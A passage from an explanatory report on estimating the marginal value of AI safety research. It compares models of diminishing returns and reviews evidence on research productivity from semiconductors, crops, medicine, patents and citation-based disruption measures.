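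After reading the comment about averages, Taylor added a correction to the original estimate. It uses an estimate of how much the field would achieve at half its size to fit a curve on which the value of each additional researcher falls exponentially as the field grows. If half of a 1,000-person field would have 70 percent of the full field's chance of success, the next researcher would be worth 38 percent as much as the average researcher.

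If that field grew to 2,000 people, exponential decay would cut the value of the next researcher by a factor of more than five, whereas logarithmic returns would only halve it. A single comment thread had modeled the value of the same career with a straight line, then a power law, and then exponential decay, and nobody in it had data for choosing among them.

### Counting research years or judging single projects

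The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and trains researchers, wanted to compare training programs without saying how research affects risk. The models it commissioned count "quality-adjusted research years". One unit is a year's work by a research scientist of average ability for machine learning, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them). A year by a more able researcher, or on a more relevant topic, counts for more. By this measure, a $110,000 workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, produced about 360 units, or 3,300 per million dollars. Paying a talented scientist $500,000 for a year of research produced 84 units, or 170 per million dollars.

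The modellers chose this unit because estimating reductions in risk would have required strong assumptions about how research leads to better outcomes. In the logarithmic model, they measured R more carefully but did not estimate k.

The discount rate still reflected a view about returns. The models discount research by 20 percent for each year it is delayed, on the grounds that a newcomer matters more to a field of three people than to a field of 300. At that rate, one research year now is worth about six research years eight years from now. Others think research will become more valuable as better AI systems and concepts become available. Someone who values it 20 percent more for each year of delay would value a research year now at less than a quarter of one eight years from now. Even without any disagreement about risk, the two views differ by a factor of about 26 on the value of research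 now relative to research in eight years.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has a model that compares projects across causes, including a small project on AI misalignment. According to a reader of Hazem's post, the model's default settings give this project a 96.4 percent chance of having no effect and, if it does have one, a 70 percent chance that the effect is good. These judgements about one project don't depend on how many other people are in the field.

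They also allow for research that makes things worse, which most of the other estimates leave out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, commented under the same post that all the difficulty lies in making one's impact positive. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, argued that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to sell, which sped up its development. If good and bad effects are equally large, a 30 percent chance of harm removes 60 percent of the value the research would have if it were certain to help. In reply, Hazem suggested a 10 percent chance, which would remove about 20 percent.

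### Where the returns figures came from

The table puts the risk-based estimates on a common scale. The figures for the 2015 tool, Kwa and the forum comment use the example inputs given above, so it is unsurprising that several are near one in a million.

| Estimate | Assumed effect of research | Basis for it | Risk removed by one more person or researcher-year, in millionths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, total score of 28 | 10% of the problem per doubling | Judgement | 10 |
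| Global Priorities Project tool | 10% of bad outcomes per doubling | The user's judgement | 1 |
| Kwa | 1–100% of the problem per doubling | Theory, and a pattern in mathematics | 1–100 |
| Comment on Taylor's estimate | 5–10% of remaining risk per doubling | Supposition | 0.7–1.5 |
| Hazem, before allowing for replaceability | 5% of remaining risk per doubling | The comment on Taylor's estimate | 0.04, or 1.2 with the corrected risk |
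| *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* | 0.01 or 2.5 percentage points for the whole field | Judgement | 0.0005 or 2 (averages) |

Productivity data from mature fields have had little direct influence on these numbers. Kwa, for example, uses the data only indirectly, by citing Cotton-Barratt for the shape of the curve.

Some of the estimates use data on AI safety itself, but those data measure only its inputs. Hazem, for example, uses a count of about 1,100 people at 113 organisations. Such counts help to estimate R, but they don't measure how much risk those people have removed.

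### Whether rough estimates are worth making

People usually defend these calculations by arguing that decisions about funding and careers require some view of what research achieves, and that it is better to write that view down. *Should you still use the ITN framework?* (2022) recommends Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from a few guessed quantities, partly because outsiders find them easier to understand and criticise. For example, Hazem's post was corrected after a member of the forecasting group spotted the mistake within six weeks, which was possible because the post gave a figure for the risk and named its supposed source.

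In *ITN 201*, Lizka (2025) accepts that rough estimates are useful for comparing narrow, well-defined problems of a similar kind, such as malaria and diabetes. For broad or speculative problems, Lizka warns of "conclusion-laundering", in which authors turn their existing opinions into numbers and the results look like independent evidence. Several of the pitfalls described in the post apply to AI safety.

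Lizka doubts that any amount of technical alignment research could bring the risk from rogue AI close to zero. If research can't reduce half of a 10 percent risk, the relative reduction applies only to the other half, and the next researcher-year in the earlier example lowers the total risk by 0.76 in a million instead of 1.5.

People can also define a problem's boundaries inconsistently across factors. Someone might count every danger from advanced AI when estimating scale, but only self-described safety researchers when estimating neglectedness. This leaves out other work that bears on those dangers, which makes an extra researcher look more valuable.

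Lizka shows how the hundredfold range can make this worse. Someone could broaden a narrow goal by adding neglected problems that would be a thousand times as valuable to solve, whether or not anyone can make progress on them. If tractability can fall by at most a factor of 100, the broader goal looks at least ten times better than the original, even though new money would go to the same work. This can happen with AI safety because people can define it narrowly, as preventing AI systems from killing everyone, or broadly enough to include making the whole long-term future go well.

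Multiplying best guesses can also mislead when the factors are related. finm gives the example of a box that holds either a nearly impossible puzzle with a $1,000 prize or a trivial one with a $1 prize. The average prize is about $500 and the average chance of success is about 50 percent. Multiplying them gives about $250, but an hour spent on the puzzle is worth only about a dollar.

AI safety could have the same structure, because the worlds in which alignment is hardest are probably also the most dangerous. Suppose two scenarios are equally likely. In one, the risk is 50 percent and doubling research removes 1 percent of it. In the other, the risk is 2 percent and doubling research removes 20 percent of it. Multiplying the average risk by the average share removed gives a reduction of 2.7 percentage points, about six times the true expected reduction of 0.45 points.

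Lizka recommends checking such estimates against a very different kind of calculation. One alternative, suggested in an online discussion, is to assess what AI safety research achieved over the past year and how much that was worth, then estimate what another 400 or so similar people would add. The person who suggested it guessed that doubling effort for a year would add about as much as the field's current yearly output, or perhaps half as much. This would still take a lot of judgement, but people could at least read the work being judged.

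Explicit estimates are easiest to defend when someone can check their inputs. Samotsvety's forecast was public, so the wrong figure could be replaced with the right one. The figure of 5 percent per doubling can't be checked this way, so a critic who thinks it is too high can offer only another guess.

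## Evidence from semiconductors, crops and medicine

Economists have long records of both research effort and its results for some mature fields, but not for AI safety. The best-known comparison of the two is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones (who also wrote the 2025 paper on spending to reduce AI risk), John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. It covers computer chips, crops, medicine, individual firms and the US economy as a whole. In almost every case, research effort had grown much faster than its results.

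Many theories of economic growth assume that a constant number of researchers can keep a technology improving by a constant percentage every year. The four economists tested that assumption.

### How the study measured research productivity

In most of the cases, output is the yearly percentage growth of a technology measure, such as bushels of corn per acre. Input is the effective number of researchers, which is R&D spending divided by the average income of men with at least a bachelor's degree. Research productivity is the ratio of the two:

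research productivity = growth rate of the technology measure / effective number of researchers

Clancy's review, also titled *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, illustrates the input measure with an industry that spent $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earned $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earned $80,000. Dividing spending by salary gives 1,000 effective researchers in both years, even if the industry employed only 500 scientists and spent the rest on equipment and materials.

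If the economists had corrected spending only for inflation, they would have counted rising salaries as rising research effort. Dividing spending by salaries also gives less weight to less talented researchers, as long as they earn less.

The basic calculation assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work, although teams sometimes duplicate each other's efforts. In their 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues also tried assuming that useful effort grows with the three-quarter power of research. For chips, this lowers the estimated fall in productivity from nearly 7 percent a year to about 5 percent.

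### Computer chips

The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues treated this as steady growth of 35 percent a year from 1971 to 2014. To measure effort, they added up research spending by 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, using patents to estimate how much of diversified companies' spending went to semiconductors.

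Doubling chip density in two years took 18 times as many effective researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity had therefore fallen by a factor of 18, or 6.8 percent a year, halving about every ten years. If productivity had stayed constant, 18 times the effort would have made density grow 18 times as fast.

The size of the fall depends on whose research is counted. Other ways of adding up the industry's spending give factors from 8 to 26. Using the industry's total factor productivity (TFP) instead of chip density can reduce the factor to 5. TFP is the output the industry gets from a given amount of labour, capital and other inputs.

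Counting only Intel's research raises the factor to 347. Intel was new in 1971 and did just 0.4 percent of the industry's research, so its later research growth greatly exaggerates the industry's. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, describe this as a general problem in new fields, where a narrow count of researchers starts low and can grow far faster than a broad one. A count of people who call themselves AI safety researchers could have the same flaw.

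### Crops

For corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, Bloom and colleagues measured output as growth in yield per acre on US farms. They counted research in two ways. The narrow definition covers work on the plants themselves, such as breeding and genetic modification. The broad definition adds work on crop protection, such as better herbicides and pesticides. The table covers roughly 1969 to 2009.

| Crop | Growth in effort, narrow | Productivity per year, narrow | Growth in effort, broad | Productivity per year, broad |
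|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 23.0-fold | −9.9% | 5.3-fold | −6.2% |
| Soybeans | 23.4-fold | −7.3% | 7.3-fold | −4.4% |
| Cotton | 10.6-fold | −3.4% | 1.7-fold | +1.3% |
| Wheat | 6.1-fold | −6.1% | 2.0-fold | −3.3% |

Research productivity fell in seven of the eight cases. The exception is cotton when pesticide research is counted along with seed research. The figures imply that cotton yields were growing nearly three times as fast at the end of the period as at the start, while this broader research effort grew by only 70 percent. Seed research alone grew more than tenfold, so productivity fell by that narrower measure.

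Corn yields, by contrast, were growing less than half as fast at the end as at the start, so research productivity fell even more than the growth in effort alone would suggest. Factors other than research, such as a changing climate or more pests, might have contributed to corn's decline, but Clancy reports that these do not easily explain the wider slowdown in US agricultural productivity.

### Drugs and disease

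For drugs, Bloom and colleagues counted the new molecular entities (drugs with a new active ingredient) that the US Food and Drug Administration approved each year. Between about 1970 and 2015, research effort grew almost 15-fold while annual approvals roughly tripled. Productivity fell by a factor of 4.9, or 3.5 percent a year. This count gives a minor drug the same weight as a major one, so it misses any change in the average value of new drugs.

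For cancer and heart disease, the output is years of life saved, calculated by multiplying three numbers: the disease's share of deaths, the years people can still expect to live, and the percentage fall in the disease's death rate. Suppose a disease causes 30 percent of deaths among people who can expect another 20 years of life. A 1 percent fall in its death rate saves 0.06 years per person, or 60 years per 1,000 people.

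The economists had no figures for research spending on each disease, so they measured effort by counting the scientific publications about it and, separately, only those that reported clinical trials.

| Disease | Growth in publications | Productivity per year, by publications | Growth in trials | Productivity per year, by trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 3.5-fold | −0.6% | 14.1-fold | −5.1% |
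| Breast cancer | 5.9-fold | −6.8% | 16.3-fold | −10.1% |
| Heart disease | 5.1-fold | −3.7% | 24.2-fold | −7.2% |

Productivity fell by both measures for every disease, though by very different amounts. For heart disease, the number of years of life saved annually was almost the same at the start and end of the period, so nearly all of the decline in productivity came from growth in the number of papers or trials. Paper and trial counts are rough measures of effort, since researchers can publish more papers without doing more research.

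The averages also hide a change of direction. For cancer as a whole, research productivity rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s, then began a steep decline. Someone who calculated the trend in 1985 would have concluded that cancer research was getting more productive.

A logarithmic model fitted to the later decline would have been badly wrong about the earlier decade, which matters for a young field. In a presentation of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bui (2025) asks whether a rise followed by a fall might be normal for new technologies. The cancer data alone are not enough to tell, because cancer research was already well established in 1975 and the rise could have come from new tools developed in other fields.

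### How steeply returns diminish

The yearly fall in research productivity is a poor guide to how hard a field's problems are becoming, because it also depends on how fast the field is expanding. To separate the two, Bloom and colleagues used a model in which productivity falls as the technology improves:

research productivity = α × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of the technology, such as chip density, and α is a constant. The difficulty exponent, β, is the percentage by which productivity falls for each 1 percent improvement in the technology. Dividing the yearly fall in productivity by the yearly growth of the technology gives an estimate of β. For chips, productivity falls 6.8 percent a year and density grows 35 percent a year, so β is about 0.2.

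| Field | Fall in research productivity per year | β | Productivity left after the technology measure doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 6.8% | 0.2 | 87% |
| Publicly traded firms (sales) | 11.1% | 1.1 | 47% |
| US economy (TFP) | 5.1% | 3.1 | 12% |
| Crop yields | 5.5% | 4.8 | 4% |

The β estimates for crops and firms come from a 2018 presentation by Bloom and colleagues, which put the figure for the whole economy at 3.4. The 3.1 in the table corresponds to the returns of about 0.32 that Erdil and colleagues give from the published paper. (If effort counts in full, returns are 1 divided by β.)

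Chips have the lowest β in the table, even though their research productivity fell faster than that of crops or the whole economy. Companies expanded chip research so quickly that productivity fell steeply despite mildly diminishing returns. Bui suggests that chip research was worth expanding so fast because its returns diminished only mildly.

In the model, if effort keeps growing at a steady rate, the technology eventually grows at that rate divided by β. Productivity falls β times as fast as the technology grows, so it falls as fast as effort grows, whatever the value of β. If a field doubles its effort every ten years, its productivity will eventually halve every ten years whether its problems are easy or hard, but the technology will improve less in that time if they are hard.

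Output per researcher in AI safety could therefore fall quickly just because the field is growing quickly, so a rapid decline alone would not be evidence of steep diminishing returns.

But comparisons of β between fields depend on the units used to measure progress. Halving the length of a transistor's sides quadruples the number of transistors that fit in a given area. If the economists had measured progress by length instead of area, the growth rate would have been half as high and β would have been 0.4 instead of 0.2. The low β for chips therefore results partly from counting transistors per area, not just from the nature of chip research. Erdil and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether a measure, its logarithm or its exponential belongs in the model.

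They also question how informative the data are about the effect of research. At a minimum, including a measure of effort should make the model fit better than assuming effort has no effect. They found that measures of effort often fail this test, even though dividing one growth rate by another still produces a value of β.

### Whether percentage growth is the right yardstick

Some critics reject the assumption that research should produce constant percentage growth. Clancy explains the disagreement with a simplified history of US corn. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from about 100 bushels to 150. Yearly growth therefore slowed from 1.5 percent to 1 percent. Research productivity fell by a third if measured by percentage growth, but it didn't fall if measured by bushels added per researcher.

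The example uses agricultural research as a whole. The result changes for research aimed at corn yields, because that research grew at least fivefold between 1969 and 2009. Its productivity fell whether yield growth is measured in percentages or in bushels. Under the broad definition of research, it fell by a factor of 12 in percentage terms and, because corn yields roughly doubled over the period, by a factor of about 6 in bushels.

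Research productivity in chips fell if progress is measured as percentage growth in transistor density, but rose if it is measured in absolute gains. Density grew about 3 million-fold between 1971 and 2014 while research effort grew 18-fold, so the number of transistors each researcher added to a chip rose by a factor of more than 150,000. In Bloom and colleagues' model, switching from percentages to absolute gains turns a decline into a rise whenever β is below 1.

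Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a blog post on the working paper by Bloom and colleagues, accepted that progress was getting harder by their measure but asked, "why should that be the benchmark?" They chose steady percentage growth in technology as the benchmark because growth theory links it to steady percentage growth in incomes. In the 2017 version of the paper, they acknowledged that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

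The medical cases are less open to this objection. Life expectancy tends to rise by a steady number of years per decade, so the economists measured years of life saved rather than percentage growth in life expectancy. They also counted new drugs rather than percentage growth in the number of drugs, and productivity still fell in these cases. These cases also most resemble AI safety, where people want to know how many percentage points of risk a researcher removes.

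### Whether new technologies replace exhausted ones

A second objection is that the study followed particular technologies for too long. As Clancy recounts, Guzey and Rischel argued in 2021 that technological progress mostly consists of creating new kinds of technology. Breeding faster horses may get harder every year, but people can invent cars instead. If this happens often enough, research as a whole can stay as productive as before even though each technology runs into diminishing returns.

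*Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* (Works in Progress, 2022) makes a similar argument about computing. Fitting more transistors on a chip may be getting harder, but engineers could make computers more powerful through parallel processing or more efficient software. Clancy cites Kressel, another contributor to the same collection, who thinks overall progress in chips remains strong when energy efficiency and other improvements are included.

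Sometimes the replacement happens within a single product. Erdil and colleagues tracked the efficiency of the chess program Stockfish from 2013 to 2024. It improved fairly gradually until 2020, then jumped when developers added neural networks. A curve fitted to the earlier years would not have predicted the jump.

If new technologies fully made up for exhausted ones, research productivity would stay constant in any measure broad enough to include both. Bloom and colleagues tested this in three ways.

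Their health data already cover several kinds of treatment, because a year of life counts the same whether it comes from chemotherapy or gene therapy. Years of life saved per trial still fell.

Bloom and colleagues also looked at publicly traded firms, which can switch to a new technology whenever it promises more profit. Across 469 firms with three decades of data, research effort grew 3.8-fold while research productivity, measured by sales growth, fell by a factor of 9.2. Only 3 percent of firms kept roughly constant productivity. The published paper also used census data on manufacturers and the number of scientists they employed, and found that productivity fell 6 percent a year. According to Clancy, Boeing and Hünermund confirmed the pattern for firms in China and Germany. But sales depend on much more than research, and a firm can grow by entering a larger market without improving its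 technology.

The broadest measure is total factor productivity (TFP) for the whole US economy. Research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Guzey and Rischel reject TFP as a measure of innovation. It can change for reasons unrelated to innovation. Clancy cites Vollrath's finding that Americans' growing spending on services and declining willingness to move explain part of the slowdown since 2000. Estimates can also vary widely. Erdil and colleagues cite two estimates of China's TFP growth since 1978, one of 3.6 percent a year and the other near zero.

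Errors of this kind would have to be huge to reverse the result for the United States. Slower TFP growth accounts for less than a factor of 2 of the 41-fold decline in research productivity, and the growth of research effort accounts for the rest. For research productivity to have stayed constant, the true rate of technological growth would have had to rise 23-fold.

The aggregate data are therefore strong evidence that new technologies have not kept overall research productivity constant in percentage terms. They are much weaker evidence about a technology's early years. Average productivity can fall across an economy even if most new fields have a productive first decade, because most research takes place in older fields.

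### Recent evidence on where the decline occurs

Bloom and colleagues compared research directly with economic growth. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, compared research with ideas, which they measured with patents, and then ideas with growth. They matched US patents to census records of firms from 1977 onwards. Over this period, R&D spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat, the same pattern as in the earlier study.

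Patents per dollar of R&D, however, went up. They fell among publicly traded firms, as earlier research had found, but those firms hold a shrinking share of US patents. Even among publicly traded firms, R&D produced more per dollar when Fort and colleagues counted citations from other firms' patents or the number of breakthroughs. (A breakthrough is a patent whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones.)

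They also estimated how a firm's patents change with its R&D spending. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 1 percent more on R&D got about 0.26 percent more patents, and by the 2010s it got 0.48 percent more. At those rates, a firm that doubled its spending would have got about 20 percent more patents in the late 1970s and 39 percent more by the 2010s. Returns to each firm's spending were still diminishing, but less steeply than before.

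In the second step, growth in a firm's patents predicted growth in its sales per worker about as well at the end of the period as at the start, or better. The decline after 2002 was in the growth that patents did not predict, which depended on factors common to all firms. One possible reason is that firms were gaining less from each other's ideas.

Fort and colleagues therefore object to how the earlier study inferred β. That study attributed the whole gap between rising research and flat growth to ideas becoming harder to find, although regulation, market structure or other factors might explain some of it. They add that the method can match any record by choosing a different β for each field and period. If β has to change over time to fit the data, it isn't the constant the model requires.

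Their own conclusion depends on patents being a good measure of ideas. Firms keep some inventions secret, and the most important ideas may go unpatented. Patents could also have become easier to get without representing more progress, though the steady link between patents and growth is evidence against this.

Other researchers explain the same puzzle differently. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, found that research in US manufacturing became much better at raising productivity between 1976 and 2018, but infer that its results also became obsolete faster. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk found that patent applications per unit of research labour rose by about 1 percent a year between 1968 and 2019, and attribute the puzzle to a shortage of research equipment and other capital. According to the essay in Works in Progress, researchers may have become worse at finding ideas,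 partly because academic careers reward prestige more than useful results and some scientists spend nearly half their time on grant applications.

If progress slows because the easiest ideas in a field run out, the same should eventually happen in any field, including AI safety. But if the cause is poor institutions or a lack of equipment, a new field with different institutions and better equipment might avoid much of the decline.

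The patent evidence most weakens the β estimates for firms and the whole economy, where many things besides research affect output. It matters less for the results on chips and crops, which come from physical measurements of the technology. In those fields, sustaining the same percentage growth usually took more and more research. Clancy finds few exceptions across the wider literature, but points out that nobody has counted ideas directly.

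### Fields with an established measure of progress

Bloom and colleagues could study only fields with good records of both output and the research behind it. They also considered aircraft speed, solar panels, genome sequencing and the price of light, but couldn't measure the research input. For example, light became cheaper because of better electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they did not know how to add up all the research that had contributed.

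The fields that remained all had good data, and everyone involved could tell whether they were making progress. Chip makers were trying to fit more transistors on a chip, and crop scientists were trying to grow more per acre. A small increase was worth having even if no further increase followed.

The chip record starts in 1971, when companies were already selling integrated circuits, and the crop records start long after farmers began weighing their harvests. None of these records covers a period when researchers were still working out what to measure, so the results describe the research effort needed to keep improving a known measure in small steps.

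## Evidence from publications and citations

Few fields have a measure of progress as clear as crop yields, but nearly all fields produce papers that cite earlier papers. Publication databases therefore cover much more of science than the records Bloom and colleagues used, including young fields and fields whose members disagree about what counts as progress. Researchers have used these databases to study how often new work displaces old work, how many topics a field covers, and how a field's best discoveries compare over time.

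### Turnover among the most-cited papers

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) studied what happens to a field as it publishes more papers each year. Their data covered 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations from 1960 to 2014, in 241 subjects.

For each subject, the study ranked the 50 most-cited papers and compared the ranking with the next year's. A correlation of 1 would mean the order stayed the same. The predicted correlation was 0.25 for a field publishing 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one publishing 100,000. Citations also became more concentrated. In electrical engineering, the top 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year and 16.7 percent when it published 100,000.

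One possible explanation is that researchers make the most important discoveries first, so later papers rarely displace them. Chu and Evans instead emphasize crowding. Readers who can't keep up with new papers understand them in relation to famous ones, so authors present their work that way to get it published and read. New ideas also compete for attention, and when too many arrive at once, none gets enough to spread through the field.

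These explanations make different predictions about a small field. If good ideas are running out, turnover depends on how many are left, and even a small field could have slow turnover if its problems were hard. If crowding is the cause, turnover depends on how many papers come out each year, so a small field should have fast turnover however hard its problems are. Its members can read most new work, and a good idea has few competitors. Slow turnover in a large field would then not show that good ideas are scarce, since researchers may be overlooking them.

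Some evidence favours crowding. In their supplementary analysis, Chu and Evans followed individual authors in electrical engineering. After adjusting for calendar year, they found that a given author's citations were about 2 percentage points more likely to go to top-1-percent papers when the field published ten times as many papers.

A field's age matters too. Within a subject, publishing ten times as many papers raised the correlation between one year's top 50 and the next by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. Two tenfold increases would add 0.18, but the gap between fields with 1,000 and 100,000 papers is 0.49. Chu and Evans can't rule out that young fields explore many directions until they settle on a productive set of core papers, and that settling on them then helps the fields grow.

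Slow turnover also doesn't have to mean slow progress. The most-cited paper in molecular biology, a 1976 description of a way to measure protein, had ranked first every year since 1982, but as Chu and Evans acknowledge, the field has hardly stagnated since then.

### How disruptive new papers are

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, studied whether new work makes earlier work obsolete. They used the CD index, also called the disruption index, which depends on what later papers cite in the five years after a paper appears:

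disruption = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. The index runs from −1, when every later paper cites both, to 1, when every one cites the paper but none of its references.

Suppose five later papers cite only the new paper, three cite only its references, and two cite both. The score is (5 − 2)/10, or 0.3. If two had cited only the new paper and five had cited both, the score would have been −0.3.

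James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62 because it replaced earlier models. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham, which used an existing theorem to develop a way to calculate the structure of electrons, scores −0.22. Both papers contributed to Nobel Prizes, so a low score doesn't mean a paper was unimportant.

Park and colleagues studied 25 million papers and found that average disruptiveness scores fell between 1945 and 2010, from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. Patent scores declined similarly from 1980. However, the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed nearly constant while the total grew.

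Park and colleagues doubted that the decline came from fields running out of easy discoveries, because fields would probably run out at different times, but the trends were similar across fields. A data problem affecting every field could also produce similar trends, though.

### The dispute over missing references

*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) identified such a problem. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, and even a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. The paper in the worked example, which had seven citations, would have scored 7/7 instead of 0.3 if the database had lost its reference list.

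A few such errors can change an average greatly. Suppose 10 percent of one year's papers score 1 because of missing references, and the rest average 0.02. The overall average is 0.118. If better record-keeping cuts the errors to 2 percent, the average falls to 0.040, even though the research is just as disruptive as before.

Holst and colleagues found 972,161 papers with a score of exactly 1 in the original data, which a bug in the plotting software had hidden from a graph of the scores. When they removed these papers, the decline almost disappeared. The decline for patents shrank substantially. They also checked the original documents for 100 papers and 100 patents with no recorded references, and 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have some.

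The check of 100 papers used SciSciNet, an open database, while the 2023 study relied mainly on the Web of Science. In a reply titled *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park and colleagues (2025) found 48 of the 100 papers in the Web of Science, which had recorded references for 45 of them. They also found that a fifth of the SciSciNet records they could classify were not research. The database included editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides.

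They then applied the critics' own statistical adjustment for missing references to the Web of Science data. Disruption still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, roughly the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. But the unadjusted averages had fallen by 0.36 in the physical sciences and 0.48 in the social sciences. So a decline probably remains, but it is much smaller than in the original graphs.

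*Nature* published the critique and the reply together in August 2026. By then the critics had changed their title to say that data errors "can partially drive" the decline. However, VUB, the Brussels university where most of them work, announced that almost all of the decline disappears once the errors are corrected. According to The Economist, the two sides still disagree about whether the critics reconstructed the Web of Science data correctly.

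Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, raised a different objection. As scientists publish more papers, citations to earlier work increase, which tends to push scores towards zero. In the worked example, 20 more papers citing only the references would lower the score from 0.3 to 0.1, even though the new paper would be cited just as often. Petersen and colleagues found no meaningful trend between 1995 and 2015 after adjusting for such changes. Park, Leahey and Funk object that this period came after the steepest part of the decline.

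*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 105 studies of this question and reports that the large majority found a decline. These include some that used no citations, such as a study of the features of 4,114 car models. Many of the citation-based studies share the same databases and use versions of the same index, so they are not independent confirmations.

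The exceptions are more relevant to AI safety. Disruption rose in fetal surgery, a young field. In AI research, it fell from 1950 to 2014 and then rose as deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, became dominant. A curve fitted to AI research before 2014 would not have predicted this rise, much as a curve fitted to chess programs did not predict the arrival of neural networks.

Even an accurate score might not measure innovation. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) describes work by Jens Newig and colleagues, who argue that high scores in the social sciences often come from relabelled ideas, missing citations and groups of researchers who ignore each other.

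### Phrases and prizes

Milojević (2015), in *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science*, measured the variety of topics in a field instead. The method counts the different phrases in a sample of 10,000 phrases from paper titles, which requires about 3,000 papers. The samples must be the same size because longer texts contain more repetition. Park and colleagues also reported less varied wording in titles, but they divided unique words by total words, a ratio that tends to fall as the text gets longer.

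In physics, astronomy and biomedicine, the number of papers grew exponentially while the variety of phrases grew linearly, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science*. Milojević later measured phrase variety across the whole Web of Science. Clancy reports that it rose from 1900 until about 2005 and then fell until 2020, apparently the longest decline in the record. The decline might mean that each idea now takes more work, but a field can also make rapid progress by concentrating on a few promising topics.

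Prizes come closer to measuring the importance of discoveries. Clancy cites a 2018 survey by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen, who asked scientists to choose the more important of two Nobel-winning discoveries. Among discoveries made since the 1940s, the scientists did not clearly prefer those from later decades, even though research effort had grown enormously. But the number of Nobel Prizes hardly changes from year to year, so the survey can't show whether the number of important discoveries grew.

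Before the 1970s, nearly 90 percent of Nobel Prizes in the sciences went to work published in the previous 20 years, compared with about half today. Recent discoveries may be less impressive, or there may be a longer queue of older discoveries that deserve a prize.

In another study Clancy reviews, Cauwels and Sornette counted celebrated scientists in physics and the life sciences. The number per capita rose from 1750 to about 1950 and has fallen since. Recognition can take decades, which lowers recent counts, although the researchers tried to correct for this. Teams also do more of the work now, so discoveries are harder to credit to one person.

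### Whether the results are logarithmic

Several of these results resemble logarithmic returns. Milojević cites estimates that the number of papers published each year doubles every 9 to 15 years. If the number of highly disruptive papers stays constant from year to year, each doubling of the literature produces about the same number of them. The count of highly disruptive papers may be unreliable, though, because papers with missing references get the highest possible disruption score.

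Chu and Evans's data show a similar pattern across fields of different sizes. They estimated the share of each field's papers with disruption scores in the top 5 percent of all papers. Multiplying that share by the size of the field gives the number of such papers.

| Papers published per year | Share in the top 5 percent for disruption | Number of such papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
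| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

The first tenfold increase in papers adds 272 highly disruptive papers and the second adds 240, which is close to a logarithmic curve, where each tenfold increase adds the same number. But these are returns to the number of papers published in a single year, not to the effort stock. If crowding causes the pattern, spreading the same papers over more years would produce more disruptive work.

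The trends over time are also weak evidence. Anything that rises by the same amount each year has a logarithmic relationship with anything that grows exponentially, even if the two are unconnected. A better test would compare fields that grew at different speeds. Under logarithmic returns, a field whose accumulated research effort doubles every five years should make twice as many breakthroughs per year as an otherwise similar field whose accumulated effort doubles every ten.

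Such a test would still need a way to value breakthroughs, and none of these measures provides one. A researcher who makes a known safety method reliable enough to use might prevent more harm than one who starts a new line of research, but would probably get a lower disruption score.

A test of logarithmic returns based on publication data would also need a separate measure of effort. The bibliometric studies treat papers as output, while Bloom and colleagues used publications about a disease as a measure of research input. Using papers to measure both wouldn't show how productive the research was.

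Physics and biology have no fixed endpoint, so a count of their discoveries can't measure progress toward one. Ten highly original AI safety papers might barely change the chance of catastrophe if the main problem remained unsolved.

### Applying the measures to AI safety

Someone could still calculate turnover, disruption or variety for AI safety, but would first have to decide which documents to count. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many researchers share their work on the forum LessWrong, its more selective offshoot the Alignment Forum, and the preprint server arXiv. Some rarely submit to journals or conferences because peer review takes months. AI companies also restrict what their staff can publish, and a former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review process affected which projects people would take on.

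A database of journal and conference papers would miss much of AI safety work. Adding forum posts could create new errors, because authors often link to earlier work in the text instead of listing references. If the database didn't record those links, a post would get the maximum disruption score as soon as one paper cited it.

Deciding which machine learning papers to include is equally hard. Research on how language models work internally, for example, attracts both safety researchers and people who study language processing for other reasons. A search by topic would include many papers whose authors had no interest in preventing catastrophe, while including only papers from safety organisations would miss relevant work done elsewhere.

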